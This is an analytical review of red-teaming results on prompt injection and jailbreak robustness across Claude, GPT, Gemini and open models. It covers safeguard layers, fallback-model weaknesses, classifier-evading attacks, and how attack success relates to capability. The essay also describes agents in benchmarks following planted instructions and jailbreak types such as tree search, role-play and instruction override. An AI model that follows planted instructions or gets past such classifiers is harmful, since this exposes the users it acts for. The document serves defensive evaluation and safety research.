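The figures for repeated attempts suggest that a model's weakness is not spread evenly over scenarios, a question the competition left open. If the older version of Shade had a 2.68% chance in every coding scenario, 200 attempts would break 99.6% of them, but it broke only 68%. Earlier models show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, where an even spread would have given 99%. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and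 78.6% for 200 without safeguards, where an even spread would have given practically 100%.

Each model thus resisted a particular attacker almost completely in some scenarios, but did not hold out against a better one. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in all 13 coding scenarios where Opus 5 had withstood 200 attempts by the older version.

Fixed benchmarks change too, which makes progress hard to follow from one system card to the next. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The later system card for Fable 5.1 lists 4.8% for the same model. In the meantime, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began to include answers from fallback models.

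The earlier article also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the later browser test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards off and in none with them on. The two results are consistent if the first test also had safeguards on, as suggested by The Decoder's remark that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. In that case, the zero applies to the model with its safeguards, and the model alone was still vulnerable.

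## Safeguards around the model and fallback to an older model

In a deployed product, other programs check what the model reads, what it writes and what it is about to do, and some can hand a request to a different model. In Anthropic's coding and browser tests of Fable 5.1, these safeguards prevented most of the injections that succeeded without them. But every coding attack that still succeeded did so after a safeguard had handed the request to an older model.

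### Checks on what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic uses two kinds of checks in its agent products. A prompt injection probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier can block the model's next tool call if it looks dangerous. Auto mode, the default setting in the coding agent Claude Code, combines the two. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages, the probe may catch it, and if the probe misses it, the classifier may still block the forwarding.

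An action check doesn't need to determine why the model attempted an action. In Anthropic's internal use, auto mode also blocked commands that exceeded Fable 5.1's permissions when no attacker was involved.

The table shows how the safeguards changed the attack success rate per attempt for Fable 5.1. The numbers in brackets are the scenarios the attacker broke. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer use scenario and 10 at each browser use scenario.

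| Test | Safeguards added | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Probes | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Probes | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser use | Probes and action checks | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

In coding, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the probes in place, the stronger attacker needed about eight attempts per success instead of two, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic did not report coding results with action checks, which might have stopped many of the remaining attacks.

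Without safeguards, attacks had succeeded in only 10 of the 110 browser scenarios, so the other 100 could not show any benefit. The attacks were also fixed ones that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero success rate doesn't show how well auto mode would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, because one checks incoming data and the other outgoing actions. If their errors were also statistically independent, a probe that misses 20% of attacks and an action check that misses 10% would together miss only 2%. But layers can miss the same attacks. Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, from 90.93% to 18.21%. The same proportional reduction would have lowered the rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. The attacks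 that got past Sonnet 5 may have been mostly ones that the probes also miss, or the probes may work less well with that model.

False alarms limit how strict a check can be. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless tool result in a thousand, it would interrupt about 5% of jobs with 50 tool calls (1 − 0.999^50).

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

Most messages in a gradual attack could have come from honest users, so a classifier strict enough to block those messages individually would also block many honest users. The full sequence is easier to distinguish, because few honest conversations move step by step towards the same harmful result.

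Even a single reply can be hard to judge without the question it answers. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads each output together with its input. This cut human testers' successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more computation.

To reduce computation, the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more compute. The first classifier can be a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the model has already produced, much like the refusal score in the hijacking experiments. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the first classifier flags about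 5.5% of exchanges.

Conversation history also affects how well harm can be detected from a model's activations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well a linear score separates harmful from harmless conversations. Separation was best when the model had the full conversation in its context, and removing the history generally made it worse. Separation was also weaker in early turns than in later ones, so a classifier may recognise a gradual attack only after the model has given some help.

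Ordinary guard classifiers may not work well on entire long conversations. In the *LongGuard* tests, guard classifiers missed far more unsafe passages when a lot of harmless text surrounded them. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that first compresses each turn into a compact representation. A second component then reads the sequence of turns and looks back at the details where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, of 0.94. That was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative tested, with half as many false alarms.

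The timing of the check matters too. *THRD* (2026) judges the conversation after the model replies, on the grounds that one slightly helpful reply is rarely a serious breach but can reveal where the conversation is going. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) concerns hateful picture stories built up over several requests. Its monitor reads all the user's inputs in order before the system generates the next image, and it caught most of the hateful stories with very few false alarms. For an agent, checking before it acts is safer because a later check can't undo a tool call.

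A classifier can also help an operator tell a malicious user from a malicious document. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) labels each conversation separately for harmful intent and harmful content. A conversation with only harmful intent is one where someone tried to get harmful content and the model refused. When there is harmful content but no harmful intent, a retrieved file or tool result may have introduced it, and blocking the user would then punish the victim of the attack.

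### When an older model answers

Anthropic's classifiers sometimes redirect a risky request to another model instead of blocking it. In Fable 5.1, requests flagged for cybersecurity go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology or AI research go to Opus 5. This fallback gives the user an answer while withholding the strongest model's abilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the fallback makes Fable 5.1 perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

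The fallback is a defence against users who might misuse the model. In an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, and the handover means that an older model reads the attacker's text. The overall success rate is then a weighted average:

*S* = *f* · *s*(older) + (1 − *f*) · *s*(main)

Here *f* is the share of requests that the older model answers, and the two *s* terms are the success rates against each model. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So

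*S* = 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%

which matches the reported 9.26%. The headline figure for Fable 5.1 in this test is almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8.

With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were again on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, which implies a success rate against it of 56.87% ÷ 0.64, or about 89%. None of the 2,826 attacks on requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly succeeded.

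These zeros don't show that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The classifier sent the requests it flagged to Opus 4.8, and those may have been harder to handle safely. The results for Opus 5 show how much this selection can matter. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, and the overall success rate was 2.68%. Even if every success had come from Opus 4.8, the rate against it would have been 2.68% ÷ 0.57, or 4.7%, which is less than half its rate when it stood in for Fable 5.1. The formula can therefore explain a past result, but it can predict a new one only if the mix of requests stays the same.

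In Anthropic's coding tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. In computer use, one of the two successful attacks was against Fable 5.1 itself, as were 8 of the 29 in browser use. The blogger paddo (2026) is therefore wrong to write, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. The next table estimates browser rates from Anthropic's percentages and the 1,100 attempts.

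| Model that answered | Share of attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 throughout | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |
| Fallback to Opus 4.8 | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Fallback to Opus 5 | 5% | 1 | 2% |

Opus 4.8 handled about a ninth of the attempts but accounted for more than two thirds of the successes. With auto mode on, the only successful browser attack on any of the four models tested came after Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

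### Why the Gray Swan benchmark shows no such gap

On the Gray Swan benchmark, fallback made no measurable difference for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that the fallback model answered (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered (0.07%). With so few successes, one more would have doubled the rate for the fallback model. The results for the earlier Fable 5 are firmer. Attacks on that model succeeded 1.13% of the time after a fallback and 1.43% of the time without one, and 60% of its runs involved a fallback.

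The difference probably comes from how the attacks were made. The coding attacker had trained against earlier Claude models, so it may have learned weaknesses that Opus 4.8 still has and Fable 5.1 does not. Similarly, the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, the version just before Opus 4.8. The benchmark's attacks had worked on several models, so they are less likely to depend on weaknesses specific to older Claude models.

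Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.8 was one of the models used to train the attacker. The benchmark also has different scenarios, so the attacker's training may not be the whole explanation. A direct test would be to run the same attacks on both models with fallback switched off. Anthropic could do this with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards.

Mowshowitz wants users to be able to turn fallback off, so that a flagged operation fails, or to have requests go to Opus 5, which he considers much safer. Letting the operation fail would protect the user from injection but leave work unfinished whenever the classifier raises a false alarm. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 as a browser fallback, though on only about 55 attempts, but the stronger coding attacker also succeeded against Opus 5. Because Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, using it for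 flagged cybersecurity requests would also give more help to the malicious users whom the fallback is meant to hold back.

### Testing a model or testing a system

An attack success rate labelled "Fable 5.1" may describe the model alone or a system of several models and classifiers, and the difference can reverse a ranking. Against the older coding attacker, the attack success rate was 9.26% for the Fable 5.1 system and 0.30% for Sonnet 5, although no attack succeeded on a request that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company deciding whether to let the product work on its code needs the system's rate, while a researcher studying whether newer models resist injection better needs the model's rate, measured on the same requests for each model compared.

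A system's test results can change while the model stays the same. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August it reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to avoid false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Tests of Fable 5 from June and September may therefore disagree even if both are accurate.

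Paddo points out that safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 percentage points because they intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking.

Test results also depend on how the tester connects to the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the developer had enabled fallback. An injection that triggered the classifier would count as a failed attack through the API without fallback, but could succeed in an app. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who looked only at the answers could attribute the results to the wrong model.

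The same problem arises outside security tests. In its alignment audit, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Those answers may be less useful to a malicious user because the fallback models are weaker.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is still the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards. Results for such products would be comparable only if developers published the share of requests each model answered and each model's success rate, with safeguards on and off.

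### Keeping untrusted text from giving commands

Probes and classifiers sometimes fail, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Another approach is to limit what untrusted text can do even when it deceives a model.

One such design divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a fixed list of steps. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the information each step needs from the emails or web pages. Ordinary software then carries out the steps and inserts that information without showing it to the planning model. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the plan contains no forwarding step. A hidden instruction to forward messages may mislead the reading model, but that model can't send anything.

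The software can also track where each piece of information came from. It might let an agent copy a meeting time from an email into a calendar, but ask the user before sending a file to an address found in the same email.

This design is less flexible because the planner has to choose the steps before anyone has read the text. That works for summarising an inbox or filling in a form, but works badly for diagnosing a crash, where each log determines what to look at next, or for installing software from its documentation, where the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Developers can let the planner see some results, which gives attackers back some influence, or ask the user for more approvals, which slows the work down.

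Even a strict separation protects only the choice of actions. A planted instruction can still distort the reading model's output, and the software will pass the error on.

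## Capability and robustness compared across models and attacks

More capable models tend to be harder to jailbreak against the same attacker, but general capability is a poor predictor of robustness to indirect prompt injection. A new model can resist one kind of attack better than its predecessor and another kind worse, so a single robustness score can be misleading.

### The gap between attacker and target

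In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. The 22 attackers were open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers had removed their safety training so they wouldn't refuse to help. The 29 targets also included commercial models, among them reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. For each pairing, the researchers ran up to four automated jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of the most successful jailbreak.

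They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. Both this score and the attack success rate lie between 0 and 1, so they converted each to a logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit is zero at 50%, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

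For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* · *δ* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how strongly the success rate depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and *b* determines the success rate when the two are equally capable. The median line across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

Take Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 62% after losing its safety training, as the attacker, and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 41%, as the target. The logits are 0.490 and −0.364, so *δ* = 0.854 and

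1.73 × 0.854 − 0.79 ≈ 0.69

which corresponds to success on 67% of requests. If the two models swap roles, the predicted rate falls to 8%. The next table applies the same line to other scores. These are predictions for a typical target, not measurements.

| Attacker's score | Target scoring 41% | Target scoring 63% | Target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 62% | 67% | 30% | 9% |
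| 80% | 90% | 67% | 31% |

More capable targets are harder for any given attacker to jailbreak. But attacks on a deployed model that is left unchanged will succeed more often as attackers improve, with the success rate rising from 30% to 90% for the weakest target here. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, the rate stays at about 30%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Reasoning models are already effective attackers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) report an overall success rate of 97% for four reasoning models working without supervision against nine targets.

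Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast human attackers' success rates, assuming that a human scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The forecast is 64% against a target that scores 80%, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. It is less reliable than the rest of the study because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure skill at jailbreaking, and near the top of the scale a few flawed questions can shift the logit substantially.

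An attacker can also get better at attacks through practice without becoming more capable in general, as Shade did in Anthropic's coding tests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture attackers trained specifically to attack models.

After the researchers excluded four early Llama models, a curve based only on MMLU-Pro scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were to their most successful attacker. The excluded models (the three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) withstood attackers far more capable than themselves. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A developer can evidently make a weak model robust, though in Llama 2's case this made the model somewhat less useful.

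### Capability scores and planted instructions

Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition on indirect prompt injection with 18 scenarios for agents with general tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents operating a graphical interface. The models differed widely in how often attacks succeeded and in how many scenarios participants broke. They broke every scenario they could try on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, but only 13 of 37 on Claude Opus 4.5.

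Capability explained little of this spread. The correlation between the attack success rate and the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so a substantial link is still possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

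Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often against the larger ones, at 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on capability.

They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that beat Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Models that resist injection well therefore seem to resist most attacks that defeat weaker models, and the few attacks that beat them seem to exploit weaknesses that nearly all models share.

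*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested 19 models on long command-line tasks. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks planted in places such as file contents, file names and terminal output. A language model judged whether the agent had acted on the planted instruction, and programs separately checked for traces such as altered credentials. The table gives the share of runs flagged by each method and how often each agent passed the task's tests without an attack.

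| Model | Compromised, according to the judge | Compromised, according to the programs | Tasks passed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 52.5% |

GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-Nano by both measures. It often treated planted instructions as legitimate preparation for the user's task, carried them out, and then completed the task. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is less certain, because it shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6 when programs rather than the judge score the runs. Compared with human labels, the judge tended to miss compromises. The researchers attribute Sonnet 4.6's low compromise rate to runs that often hit a spending limit and stopped early, so it should not be ranked as the most robust model.

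Weak agents can look safe because they fail at everything, including the attack. For a command-line attack to succeed, the agent has to reach the planted text, decide to follow it and be able to carry it out:

*P*(compromise) = *P*(reach) × *P*(follow) × *P*(carry out)

Suppose a weak agent reaches the text in half of its runs, follows 40% of the instructions it reads and successfully carries out 40% of those it follows. It is compromised in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of runs. A strong agent that always reaches the text, follows only 25% of the instructions and always carries them out successfully is compromised in 25% of runs. The strong agent is compromised more often even though it is better at rejecting the instructions. GPT-5-Nano's low pass rate is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has measured the three factors separately. Competence also can't explain why GPT-5 did worse than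 GPT-5.4, since both passed the same number of tasks.

The software around the model mattered too. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop would occur in any rerun limited to attacks that had already succeeded. Still, the models' order changed between the two settings, so a ranking from one agent may not hold in another.

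Across the models in INFUSE, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and the success rate was −0.28. Squaring it shows that MMLU-Pro explains about 8% of the variation in success rate, and the same calculation gives 10% for the competition. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports a similarly weak link for jailbreaks, with capability benchmarks explaining about 10% of the variation in resistance.

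These figures look hard to reconcile with the 83% that Panfilov and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from the range of models tested. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, while the competition included mostly leading models, which vary less in capability, so differences in training stand out more. INFUSE included small models, but there the link between capability and robustness may be weak because small models also fail to carry out the attacks.

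### Reasoning models and ordinary models, attack by attack

Average success rates can conceal large differences between attacks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones from the same families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama) on 35 tests in seven categories. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones.

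| Type of attack | Number of tests | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tree search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as an unrestricted assistant | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Hidden terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malicious software | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
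| Getting the model to output a harmful web script | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The reasoning models did better in the last three categories and worse in the other four. Their small overall advantage depends on how many tests each category contained. If every category counted equally, the averages would be 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the ordinary ones, which reverses the order. The overall figures are therefore no evidence that reasoning makes models safer or less safe.

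The category averages also hide opposite effects. Tree search succeeded 3.7% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For Llama, it succeeded less often on the reasoning model (25.9%) than on the ordinary model (48.1%). These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so each is probably based on only 27 outputs, but DeepSeek's rise from one success to 22 is too large to be chance.

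The models in each pair also differed in more than reasoning. Meta's ordinary Llama model had 70 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's reasoning version had 49 billion. The ordinary Qwen model was specialized for programming. The results show how unevenly these six models resisted attack, but they can't isolate the effect of a chain of thought.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found similar unevenness when it tested 30 attacks on ten models, using the same software and judge throughout. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, and each succeeded at least 50% of the time. Newer and stronger models often had low averages but remained very vulnerable to a few attacks. An average hides the most successful attack, which is the one that matters to an attacker who can try all 30.

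### Three Anthropic models and four kinds of jailbreak

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between model families. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with up to four kinds of automated jailbreak, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, rated the reply harmful.

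| Kind of jailbreak | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search over many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked. Their rates are per attempt, with six disguises for each request, while the persuasion and tree-search rates are per request. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had involved different requests, the disguises would have broken only 1% of requests. (The figures for repeated rewriting come from incomplete runs that covered different sets of topics, so they don't support a close comparison.)

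Across the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5 was the most robust at every judging threshold, but the order of the other two depends on the threshold. If a single judge's vote were enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

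Fable 5 also replied less often, returning some text to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only attempts that received a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three, between 9.7% and 12.1%. Persuasion's success rates still differed widely, at 3.1% against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. He concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from declining to reply, while its resistance to persuasion is real.

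That conclusion needs some care because each model answered a different selection of prompts, so the remaining attempts don't test every model on the same prompts. Some of the empty replies may also have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model.

A more serious problem is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. The line that Panfilov and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. For tree search, raising the success rate from 5.02% to 8.75% would require the attacker's MMLU-Pro score to rise from, say, 60% to 68%, which a change of attacker could easily achieve. For persuasion, going from 0.42% to 7.63% would require a rise from 60% to 89%. The slope comes from other models and test conditions, so these numbers show only the scale of the effect. Still, they suggest that the change of attacker alone is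 unlikely to explain the loss of resistance to persuasion.

Anthropic's own single-message tests, which did not involve Franco's attackers, also found the model behind Fable 5.1 weaker than its predecessor.

The three models also failed on different topics. On cybersecurity, 9.2% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's worst topic was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. On child safety, however, tree search succeeded half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. A company choosing between these models would need to know which topics its users are likely to raise.

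Fable 5.1 resisted instructions planted by third parties far better than Fable 5 did on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it was worse at resisting persuasive users. A model can reject a planted instruction by working out that it didn't come from the user. This doesn't help against a jailbreak that does come from the user, because the model then has to decide whether to believe the user's stated purpose.

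### How much a successful jailbreak gives the attacker

An attack that makes a model comply can also make its answer worse. If the attacker hides the request in a complicated code, for example, the model has to decode it before it can work on the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tax for Anthropic by applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks and comparing the models' accuracy with and without them. The test measured how well a model works under a jailbreak, not how often the jailbreak gets past a refusal. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak applied, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark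 than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, partly because they are better at decoding ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers only slightly reduced the performance of every model above Haiku 4.5. The gap between strong and weak models therefore depends on which jailbreaks are tested. Extra thinking also contributed to the gap, since only Opus 4.6 ran at the maximum thinking setting.

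In absolute terms, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6. Together with the relative losses, these figures imply that the jailbroken Haiku 4.5 answered roughly 41% of questions correctly and the jailbroken Opus 4.6 roughly 85%. If harm were proportional to accuracy, Opus 4.6 would be the safer model only if attacks on it succeeded less than half as often as attacks on Haiku 4.5.

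The difference could be much larger in tasks with many steps. If a plan requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes about 20% of such plans, while one that gets each right 41% of the time completes about one in 7,500. This calculation exaggerates the gap because it assumes that errors are independent and that the attacker can't correct them. The tax may also be higher in such tasks. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. Even in the multiple-choice tests, accuracy tended to fall more on questions that required more reasoning.

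The best attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It automatically searches for text that gets a request past the classifiers without changing the question itself. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less useful to attackers.

### Why the effect of capability is hard to isolate

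Developers usually improve a model's capability and its safety training at the same time, so if newer models are more robust, either change could be the cause. Panfilov and colleagues used the same MMLU-Pro score to represent a target's capability and its ability to defend itself, because developers rarely disclose how much effort they put into safety training. Their curve can therefore predict which targets will resist attacks, but it doesn't show that capability protects them.

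Comparing a model with a version given extra reasoning training is closer to a controlled comparison. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ForesightSafety Bench* that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. They see this as evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and safety. But Speciale may simply have received less safety training, in which case a developer could avoid the added vulnerability.

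Comparing models of different sizes within one family is another partial control, and it shows no consistent trend. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from many-shot examples, but size did not predict the outcome in Young's TEMPEST tests. In INFUSE, the larger of the two Llama models resisted injection better, as did the larger of the two Gemma models, but Qwen2.5 32B did worse than Qwen2.5 14B. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised jailbreaks separately for each open model and found that medium-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families. Vulnerability peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. Newer models were not always more robust either, as the attack succeeded 71.6% of the time on Qwen3.5 9B and 57.8% on the older Qwen2.5 7B.

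Replaying old attacks also makes new models look more robust than they are. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But some of those attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were developed against Gemini 3 Pro. The collection has at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of its 2,679 attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, the success rate on the rest would still be about 36%. This selection effect therefore explains at most a third of the difference between the two models. New attacks written for Gemini 3 Pro might still reduce the remaining gap.

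Rankings also depend on whether a test includes attacks. Tong and colleagues found that Llama models looked robust when asked harmful questions directly, but jailbreaks raised their rate of harmful answers at least several-fold. Claude models hardly changed, and some did better under attack.

The strongest evidence about what makes models robust comes from developers' deliberate efforts to protect them. Davies reports that more capable models were only slightly more robust, whereas one comparison of safeguards showed a roughly 40-fold improvement, which he attributes to targeted investment in classifiers and additional training. He also found that robustness varied with the subject, the provider and how users accessed the model. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards have improved, but the institute got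 around them in every system it tested.
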